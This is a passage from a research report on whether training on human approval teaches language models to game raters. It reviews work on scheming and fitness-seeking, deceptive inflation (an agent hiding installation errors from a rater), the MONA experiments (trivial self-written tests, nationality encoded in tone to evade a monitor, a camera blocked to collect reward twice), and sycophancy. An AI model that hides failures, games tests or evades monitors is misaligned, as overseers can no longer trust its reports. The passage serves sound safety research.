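This condition often fails when paid annotators judge answers to other people's questions. It holds more often when users rate answers to their own prompts, because the way someone asks a question gives clues to how they will judge the answer. It may also hold for AI judges with a separate rubric for each prompt, since a model can guess from the task what the rubric is likely to contain.

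Even then, a simple rule of answering technically when the question uses technical terms would capture the whole gain in this example. Working out what the rater will accept helps a model only when there are too many kinds of rater and task for a manageable set of rules to cover, and when the model's guesses are accurate enough to do better than such rules.

### One general strategy or a patchwork of habits

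Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes models that would pursue such a strategy deliberately. A "training-gamer" understands its training process and optimises for reward on the episode. Carlsmith uses "reward" for any feedback signal used to update the model, and "episode" for roughly the period over which training actively pushes the model to do well, which may differ from what engineers call an episode. Some training-gamers would seek reward to gain power later. Others, which he calls reward-on-the-episode seekers, would want it for its own sake.

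Carlsmith thinks that advanced AI systems trained on careless human feedback would by default pretend to have better motives than they do, because such feedback rewards the pretence. He finds it plausible that they would also become training-gamers. In this report's terms, a reward-on-the-episode seeker has a goal about the rating.

Alex Mallen's 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats reward-seekers as part of a larger group. Mallen's argument is based on a causal graph in which a model's motivation leads to actions, the actions lead to rewards, the rewards change the weights, and those changes determine whether the motivation will influence the model's behaviour in deployment. Mallen describes three kinds of motivation that could do about as well as possible in this process.

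A fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment or something shortly before it in the graph, such as reward. A schemer wants something that comes after influence in the graph, such as long-term power, and seeks influence as a means to it. A "kludge" is a patchwork of motivations from further back in the graph that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. A model that likes confident prose, agrees with users and adds headings to long answers would be a kludge.

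All three behave nearly alike in training, so the reward they earn does not favour any of them. Mallen therefore considers other pressures. A single goal that applies in every context may have an advantage because success in any context reinforces it, while only legal summaries reinforce a habit of writing them well. Training methods that favour simpler networks might also make a single goal more likely. Schemers are simple in this way too, but they must also reason about why reward serves their long-term aims. If that reasoning never makes a difference during training, it may disappear and leave a fitness-seeker.

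A rater's belief comes just before her rating in this graph. Mallen's definition extends to aims very close to reward, such as performing well by the training criteria, so a goal about the rater's beliefs falls near the edge of the family. He also lists an AI that wants above all for things to look good to its developer. He considers this motivation highly natural, though he expects it to come with a kludge of other drives. Another variant is an AI that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has come to think that users want whatever training rewards, which resembles a model that follows the rater's believed preferences.

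The graph also gives a reason to expect models to learn a goal that isn't about beliefs. When a frozen reward model supplies the scores, an answer can earn reward without affecting what any rater believes. A model that aimed to convince an imagined reader would score lower than one that aimed at the score itself whenever the two aims called for different answers, as with the summaries whose labelers preferred shorter versions than the reward model did. The argument for goals about beliefs is stronger when people, or AI judges that reason about the answer, do the rating during training.

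Mallen says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, describes his cases as idealised extremes, and expects real systems to have mixed motivations. He adds that developers can make it easier for well-intentioned models to score highly. One way is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly allows or requests behaviour that would otherwise count as cheating, so that a model can do it without acting against instructions.

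He adds that one kind of fitness-seeker doesn't have to reason about its reward before every action, because it can store most of the results of that reasoning as habits. Explicit reasoning takes time, so this makes such a model more plausible, but it also makes the model much harder to distinguish from a kludge.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

When a language model runs commands or searches the web, the rater doesn't see much of the work it does, so it can look better than it is in ways that go well beyond style. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically which behaviour earns the highest ratings in this situation.

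They assume that the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, except that she compares what she believes happened. Let $s$ be the full course of events during a task, $G(s)$ its true value to the rater, and $O(s)$ the part of it that she observes. Her belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ assigns a probability to each course of events $s'$ that might explain the observation. The value that she perceives is then

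$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

With enough comparisons, a reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy $\pi$ to maximize average perceived value, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, although developers want to maximize average true value, $J(\pi)$.

In their main example, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then a toolkit called CUDA. The rater sees only a log. If the agent installs CUDA normally, the log shows whether the installation succeeded. The agent can also add a command that hides error messages. If it does and the installation fails, the log looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver.

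Installing the driver is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Suppose that hiding a failure subtracts another point and that the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. Suppose also that a rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped early (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth $1-5-1=-5$). She then values the log at −2, the average of the two.

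| | Value if CUDA installs | True value if it fails | Perceived value if it fails | Average true value | Average perceived value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log errors normally | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is worse for the rater but looks better to her, so RLHF selects it unless she is suspicious enough. If she puts the probability of a hidden failure at $q$, she values an empty log at $1-6q$, which falls below the −4 she gives an openly reported failure once $q$ exceeds 5/6. Lang and colleagues trained agents on the simulated choices of such a rater, and the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted.

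They call this failure deceptive inflation. Its definition uses the average overestimation error $\bar E^{+}(\pi)$, which is the average amount by which perceived value exceeds true value, with cases where it doesn't exceed it counted as zero. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it has both a higher overestimation error and a higher perceived value. In the example, honest logging has no overestimation error. Hiding errors has an error of 1.5, because half the time the rater sees −2 where the truth is −5. (When answers are simply right or wrong and the rater is sure of her verdict, the overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted.)

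Suspicious raters cause a different problem. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point. But a rater who is 90% sure that an empty log conceals a failure values this at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and reporting any failure is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly, so RLHF selects the attempt. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent does worse work to make the rater underestimate it less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly meeting proving how hard she has worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

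Their central theorem says that these are the only ways to fail in this setting. Write $\bar E^{-}(\pi)$ for the average underestimation error. Perceived value minus true value is then overestimation minus underestimation:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^{+}(\pi) - \bar E^{-}(\pi)$$

Suppose RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal and would not select the truly optimal one. The selected policy then has higher perceived value and lower true value than the optimal policy, so the gap between perceived and true value is larger. Because that gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, the selected policy must have more overestimation (deceptive inflation), less underestimation (overjustification), or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The conclusion also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without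 a separate reward model.

This result shows that when raters see only part of what happened, the highest-scoring behaviour can depend on what the raters believe about the rest. A model that learned only to use a certain tone would not find that behaviour. In the example, whether hiding errors raises the score depends on how suspicious the rater is, and training with enough data responds to that suspicion.

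Deceptive inflation does not show that a model has a goal about anyone's beliefs. Its definition mentions only errors and scores. The agents in the experiment came from value iteration, an algorithm that calculates a number for each action in each of only seven states. An agent hides errors because hiding them has the higher number. It has no representation of the rater, so deceptive inflation can occur in a system that clearly lacks a goal about the rater's beliefs.

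The theorem is also about the policy with the highest possible score, given unlimited data. Real training stops earlier, and the model might never learn the trick. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex situation or average over them. The failure depends on the rater not knowing exactly how the model behaves. If she knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the value she perceived would equal the true value on average.

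Lang and colleagues tried to solve this problem in four small cases by telling the learning algorithm what raters believe. The agent found the best policy in three of them, once by luck. In the fourth, the example in the table, it still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the ratings contain no information about how the rater would value each kind of success separately.

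### Changing what the rating depends on

If the incentive to influence raters comes from how ratings are used in training, developers may be able to change that incentive by using ratings differently. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which take the action their overseer would approve of most instead of working out which action leads to the best result. Any foresight then comes from the overseer. Such an agent has no reason to carry out a long plan that the overseer would not endorse step by step, but it still has a reason to make each step look good to the overseer.

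An action might also interfere with how approval reaches the agent, for instance by altering the record of ratings. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, addressed this risk by decoupling the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. Their agent takes one action and requests feedback on a second, independently sampled one, whereas an ordinary approval-trained agent gets feedback on the action it takes. If the action taken corrupts the feedback, the corrupted score goes to the second action, so training does not systematically favour the corruption. They compared this method with ordinary approval training to find out whether decoupling was needed or short-sighted training was enough by itself.

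Decoupling gives less protection against persuasion. An overseer normally has to read a written answer to judge it, and reading it is how she is persuaded. A misleading answer would therefore get a higher rating whenever she was asked to rate it.

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at time $t$ with its own reward and the rewards that follow, usually with less weight on later ones. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an approval score:

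$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_t + r^{A}_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The approval score $r^{A}_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's results. Under MONA, an agent gains nothing from setting up a trick that earns reward in a later step, unless the overseer approves of the set-up.

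The team tested this in three environments designed to encourage such tricks. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. It earned high reward in training, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Under MONA, with the same scores for each step, the model earned less reward in training and wrote better code.

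In another environment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The conventionally trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone instead. It described a Welsh teacher, whose loan it was supposed to accept, as having a very low ratio of debt to income, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. Changing the nationality on an application changed the conventionally trained model's decisions but not the MONA-trained model's.

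The remaining environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, but agents trained with MONA did not.

A variation on the loan experiment shows that a frozen evaluator still responds to what it reads and that training can find and exploit those responses, which bears on the argument that such an evaluator has no mind to influence. The researchers scored each rewritten application by how well a frozen copy of a decision-making model decided after reading it. The model in training learned to write about applicants in a tone that led the frozen copy to take nationality into account. The experiment leaves open whether the model was trying to influence the frozen copy or had learned a rule that linked nationalities to tones, but it does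 show that a difference in style can matter entirely because of its effect on a reader.

Under MONA, an agent still has an incentive to mislead the person who approves its actions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but it does have one to control the approval score for its current action, for example by making a human rater think the action will turn out well. They suggest that an agent could explain its action before the overseer scores it, but note that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Because the approval score depends on the overseer's expectations rather than real outcomes, the future affects the reward only through what she believes about it.

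Developers could instead show raters what an answer leads to, perhaps in a simulation, so that approval depends less on first impressions. This could reduce the reward for sycophancy, but approval based on outcomes can also bring back multi-step tricks, as it did with the frozen copy in the loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep approval independent of outcomes and to use other methods against single-step tricks, such as giving overseers better tools for judging an answer.

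Restricting an agent to plans that its overseer understands can also rule out good ones. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this objection. They propose MONA for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for current ones, whose failures they expect developers to notice and correct.

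Mallen suggests that developers might recover some of the lost performance. If MONA produced a model that cares only about the reward for its current action, developers could drop the approval score in deployment and tell the model that all its actions now share one final reward. In theory, it would then pursue that reward as effectively as a conventionally trained model. But he gives no experimental evidence, and he warns that MONA might just as well produce a kludge.

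### Why training behaviour cannot settle the question

Changing the reward can make a model gain more or less from influencing a rater's beliefs, but it does not determine which of several equally rewarded motivations the model learns. If two models match in how likely they are to give each possible answer to every training prompt, more ratings of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

The two models may still develop differently as training continues. The gradient in the update formula depends on a network's internal workings as well as its answers, so the same reward can change two networks in different ways. The motivation that survives then depends on the network's starting point, the answers it happened to produce during training, and the changes its structure makes easy.

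A mistake in the loan experiment shows how much a model's existing tendencies can affect the result of training. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The conventionally trained model still did not mention it and continued to encode it in its tone. The researchers think that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, so it rarely produced the responses that would have earned the extra reward. Someone who saw only the finished model might well have concluded that it was evading a monitor, although this run did not penalise mentioning nationality.

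Developers can keep some high-quality judgements out of training, as the MONA team did with its held-back tests, and check whether the model does worse on them than its training reward suggests. Mallen points out that a poor result would be evidence of misalignment but would not show which motivation caused it.

He also discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A model that wanted reward on the current episode and trusted the offer should set its reward to the maximum. A model that wanted its reader to believe the answer would gain nothing from a higher reward, so it could pass the test.

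## Does sycophancy show that models track what people believe?

Sycophancy is the best-studied case in which a language model's answers change with its reader's views. A model that only preferred some outputs to others would not change its answers in this way, so sycophancy is evidence against the simplest version of the style view. It is less clear whether sycophancy shows that models learn anything more than to agree with whatever the user has said.

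### Measuring agreement

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published an early measurement of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their prompts, a user describes his background and opinions, then asks a question about politics, philosophy or language research that has two possible answers. The score is the share of the model's answers that fit the user's opinions, so 50% is neutral.

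Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in more realistic conversations. They tested five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) on four tasks:

- **Feedback.** The assistants commented on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. Their comments became more positive if the user said he liked the text or had written it, and more negative if he said he disliked it.
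- **Pushback.** After a correct answer, the user replied that he didn't think it was right and asked whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes switched to a wrong answer, even when they had stated high confidence in the right one.
- **Suggested answers.** A user who tentatively proposed a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.
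- **Repeated mistakes.** The assistants could name the authors of 15 famous poems. If a user credited a poem to the wrong poet, they often analysed it under that poet's name without correcting him.

The feedback task is the most useful one for testing the style view. A habit of writing warmly could explain why an assistant praises a poem to its author, but not why it judges the poem more harshly when the user dislikes it. The assistant must be responding to something about the user, though perhaps only to the words "I really dislike".

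Later studies found that sycophancy persisted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, compared 11 leading models with people. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal conduct. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. According to the news site The Decoder, users still consistently preferred these models.

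These results matter for judging harm, but they are weaker evidence that models track beliefs. A model that affirmed everybody, whatever they thought, would also affirm users more often than people do. One test in ELEPHANT, a benchmark for this kind of social sycophancy, has the same problem. The test presents a dispute from one party's side and then from the other's, and counts the model as sycophantic if it absolves both. A model with a fixed habit of absolving people would fail even if its answers didn't depend on who was asking.

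For factual questions, current models differ widely. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models questions along with a user's suggestion that conflicted with the model's own answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. (Half of the suggestions were correct, so some of these changes were improvements.)

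### What raters reward

Sharma and colleagues also asked whether human ratings encourage sycophancy. They took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train its models and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It was right about 71% of the time on comparisons not used to fit it, close to the accuracy of a large reward model trained on the same data.

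Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6%, so agreement gave an answer only a slight advantage.

Sharma and colleagues tested what happens when agreement and truth conflict by writing prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the correction that explained the mistake, but less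 reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

The crowd-workers were judging answers to other people's misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. A false answer did not flatter them, so when they chose one, they presumably found it convincing or shared the mistake. The researchers had also made the false answers unusually persuasive by generating 4,096 for each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The result shows that raters can reward a persuasive answer that agrees with someone else's mistake, but it does not show how often raters see such answers in ordinary training.

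### How training amplifies agreement

A small bias in the ratings can have a large effect on the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the conditions under which training against a reward model increases agreement with false beliefs. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses a false belief expressed in prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. Training starts from a model $\pi_0$ and, as in ordinary RLHF, maximises the average reward $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from $\pi_0$.

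Suppose training finds the exact optimum $\pi^*$. Then $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$ must be the same for every answer to a given prompt, because otherwise moving a little probability to the answers where it is higher would improve the total. Rearranging this gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Here $\eta$ measures how hard training pushes for reward. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over the starting model's answers, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The rate of agreement after training is the starting model's average of $A\,e^{\eta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the rate of agreement before training leaves

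$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A\,e^{\eta r}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\eta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(A,\,e^{\eta r})}{Z}$$

The numerator is the covariance between agreeing and the exponentiated reward, measured on the starting model's answers. If agreeing answers tend to score higher, the covariance is positive and training increases agreement.

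In an invented example, a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Agreement earns a reward of 1, and correction earns 0. With $\eta=1$, the average of $e^{\eta r}$ is $0.2\times2.718+0.8=1.344$, and the covariance is $0.544-0.2\times1.344=0.275$. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.205, so agreement rises from 20% to about 40%. The same reward produces a smaller increase if the starting model rarely agrees, raising agreement from 1% to just 2.7%.

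When training pushes only lightly, the direction of change depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. Under stronger pressure, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh the average. The next example, also invented, has two kinds of agreement:

| Answer | Reward | Before training | $\eta=0.1$ | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1 | 80% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 9.0% |
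| Clumsy agreement | 0 | 18% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Persuasive agreement | 4 | 2% | 2.7% | 31.7% | 90.7% |

Agreeing answers earn 0.4 on average, while a correction earns 1. Light training reduces agreement slightly, but heavier training makes it the usual response, and nearly all agreeing answers are then persuasive. This is one way unintended sophistry (becoming better at convincing evaluators that wrong outputs are right) could develop.

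Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia trace the reward gap to comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. They average, over these pairs, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher reward on average if and only if this number is positive. It can be negative even when raters usually prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, because one strong preference for a correction can outweigh several weak preferences for agreement. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is $(9\times0.41-4.60)/10$, or about −0.09 (these numbers are also invented).

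They suggest that raters might favour agreement either because an agreeing answer can seem kinder to the user or because the rater may share the user's mistake. Because of the second reason, they conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update to putting too much weight on short-term signals of users' approval, which is at least compatible with this conjecture.

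To test the theory, they used a set of factual prompts, each containing a user's mistake. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then drew several answers from a different model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The difference in average scores therefore predicted the direction of the change even for a model whose answers weren't used to calculate it.

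The derivation doesn't explain why a model agrees, but it shows that the rewarded property need not be a feature of the text. "Yes, it's Sydney" agrees with one user's view and contradicts another's, so a model that learns to earn this reward must infer the user's view from the prompt.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose to stop the amplification by subtracting a penalty $\lambda(x)$ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. They chose it so that training leaves the rate of agreement no higher than before and otherwise changes the result of RLHF as little as possible:

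$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its other answers. In the first example about Sydney, $m_1=e$ and $m_0=1$, so the penalty is 1. This cancels the advantage of agreeing, so the share of agreeing answers stays at 20%.

The penalty limits how often the model agrees, but not how convincingly. In the second example, with $\eta=1$, a penalty of about 0.85 would hold agreement at 20%. The persuasive kind would still grow from 10% to about 86% of agreeing answers, because the penalty is the same for both kinds.

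The proposal is theoretical, and its inventors did not train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing the best of several answers. Developers need a detector that reliably recognizes agreement, even though users often imply their views without stating them. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

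### Sycophancy before RLHF

Training on ratings can amplify sycophancy only if the model is already sycophantic, and several studies find sycophancy in models that have never been trained on ratings. Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. However, the writer nostalgebraist reran one of their tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy increase during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but noted that sycophancy was already present when that stage began.

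Imitation of human text is a plausible source of sycophancy. People who reply to someone's opinion often share it, and a text that attributes a claim to a professor usually treats the claim as true. A model trained to continue such text could learn to agree even if nobody had approved of its answers.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three small open models, using three benchmarks. On the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, the models agreed with the user at these rates:

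| Model | Base model | After imitation stage | After preference stage | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across the three models and three benchmarks, the preference stage increased sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase in the table occurred during a stage of OLMo 3's training that Yang and colleagues classify as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They also found that the imitation stage had far more training examples than the preference stage and included the most sycophantic datasets.

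Human approval may still have contributed indirectly, because models that had themselves been trained on preferences wrote many of the imitation examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports a different result for OLMo 3 7B, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the preference stage. Part of that increase may not come from raters preferring agreement. When the paper's researchers trained 15 models, each on comparisons between answers from two other models, the difference in sycophancy between those two strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became.

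Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a model changes its answer only if a claim's influence exceeds the model's initial confidence. They measure confidence as the correct answer's lead over the suggested one in log-odds, and influence as how much the claim reduces that lead. If a base model's lead is 1 and the claim reduces it by 2, the answer changes. If post-training raises the initial lead to 4, the same claim no longer changes the answer, even though it still reduces the lead by 2.

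Yao and colleagues found that models start giving weight to a claim in the prompt during pretraining, but that their tendency to give way when a user merely objects comes mostly from post-training. All the base models they tested were influenced by a claim in the prompt, and more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable person. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that detected the effect of a suggested answer within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. When a user objected without making a case, base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave way more often than its base model. If the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, since a model that was weighing evidence should need more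 of it to abandon a firm answer.

### A user's opinion as evidence

Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may be models treating the user's claim as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave two GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models questions that they normally answered correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. Claims attributed to an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool swayed the models much more than the user's belief did. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source. Who was asking still made some difference, since the user had more influence than a neutral third party.

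They also varied who would see the answer. In one version, they told the model that its answer would go to the user, who could respond to it. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer. In both, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both versions, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood who the audience was.

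A model with the goal of pleasing or convincing the user should have stopped agreeing when he could no longer read the answer. A model with the goal of getting a high score had no reason to follow a false claim in either version, unless it treated the claim as evidence. The result is good evidence against a goal about the user's beliefs in this kind of task. It is still consistent with a habit of agreeing that formed because agreement pleased raters and now persists even when there is no one to please. Also, treating a user's view as evidence makes the most sense on multiple-choice questions with correct answers.

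Experiments on two smaller open models provide further support. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tasks, but they became less willing to accept corrections from credible sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. Similarly, among the current models, Opus 5 resisted the user more than Sonnet 5 did, but it adopted a reliable source's answer much less often (27% against 98%).

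This explanation works less well for feedback. The assistants in Sharma and colleagues' experiment judged a poem more favourably when the user claimed to have written it, though that claim is hardly evidence that the poem is good. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent sign that excessive praise or moral validation relies on the same mechanism as deference on factual questions.

### What happens inside a model when it agrees

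A model that agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia may still represent the right answer internally. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for signs of this in attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Pandey identified the heads most active in distinguishing true statements from false ones, and those most active when a user presses the model to accept a false statement. In twelve open-weight models, the two groups shared 40 to 87% of their heads.

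Switching off the shared heads in the small model Gemma 2 2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81% but hardly changed its accuracy in judging isolated statements. Pandey concludes that the heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, and that sycophantic models detect the error but agree anyway. When Meta updated Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, sycophancy fell to about a tenth of its earlier level but the shared heads remained, which suggests that training changed how the model uses the signal.

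Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a different process in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They copied internal activity from a run without a user's opinion into a run with one, layer by layer, to see where this restored the correct answer. In the 32-layer model Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to affect the final position in the prompt around layer 12. The answer was not determined until layer 17 or later, when the attention heads that would have retrieved the correct answer retrieved the user's instead. Switching off a few of the early heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly.

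On this account, the opinion affects which answer the model retrieves, so the model may never have settled on a correct answer that the opinion then overrides. Chen and colleagues also object that earlier studies, including Pandey's, rarely separated heads that carry the opinion from heads that output the answer. Both accounts could be partly right, since a model might detect that a statement is suspect without retrieving the correct alternative.

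The difference matters to whether sycophancy could be deceptive, because a model can misrepresent only information it has. But even if Pandey is right, a model that follows a rule of agreeing with the user regardless of the facts would show the same internal signs as one that is trying to please or persuade the user.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement and flattery share a mechanism. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, they compared models' internal states for replies that agree with a true claim, agree with a false one, or praise the user, using only questions the model could answer correctly. The two kinds of agreement looked almost identical in early layers but had separated by the middle layers, while praise was distinct throughout. Adding the internal pattern for one behaviour increased that behaviour and left the others nearly unchanged. The unaltered model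 almost never endorsed a false claim on these easy questions, so the result may be less informative about models that do so without this intervention.

Yielding to pressure also looks separate. Chen and colleagues found that when a user asked "Are you sure?" without naming another answer, a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that the heads that most influence such changes of answer attend disproportionately to expressions of doubt. We would expect this if the model followed a rule triggered by a cue in the prompt.

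If a single goal of winning approval caused all these behaviours, weakening that goal should weaken them all. The separate mechanisms fit better with a set of separately learned responses. They do not rule out a common cause, though, because an intervention on agreement might act on a later step, after the shared goal has taken effect.

A more direct test would separate what a user believes from what he rewards. A user could say that he thinks the answer is B, but that he gives his highest ratings to replies that prove him wrong. A model that had simply learned to agree with users would still answer B, while a model that acts on its estimate of what the user prefers would look for a reason to disagree.

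## Does training on approval teach models to get wrong answers accepted?

A sycophantic model tailors its answers to an opinion the user has stated. Many raters, however, state no opinion and only judge whether an answer is right. If they lack the time or skill to check it, they reward answers that seem right to them, so training on their approval could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

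In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would produce this effect. They call it unintended sophistry, because no developer meant to cause it. In earlier experiments, researchers had usually produced misleading behaviour on purpose, for instance by prompting a model to deceive people or by designing a reward that was easy to exploit.

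### How the experiment worked

Their hypothesis involves three rewards. The first, $R^*$, is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of a person with limited time. The third, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic score that training maximises as a stand-in for people's verdicts.

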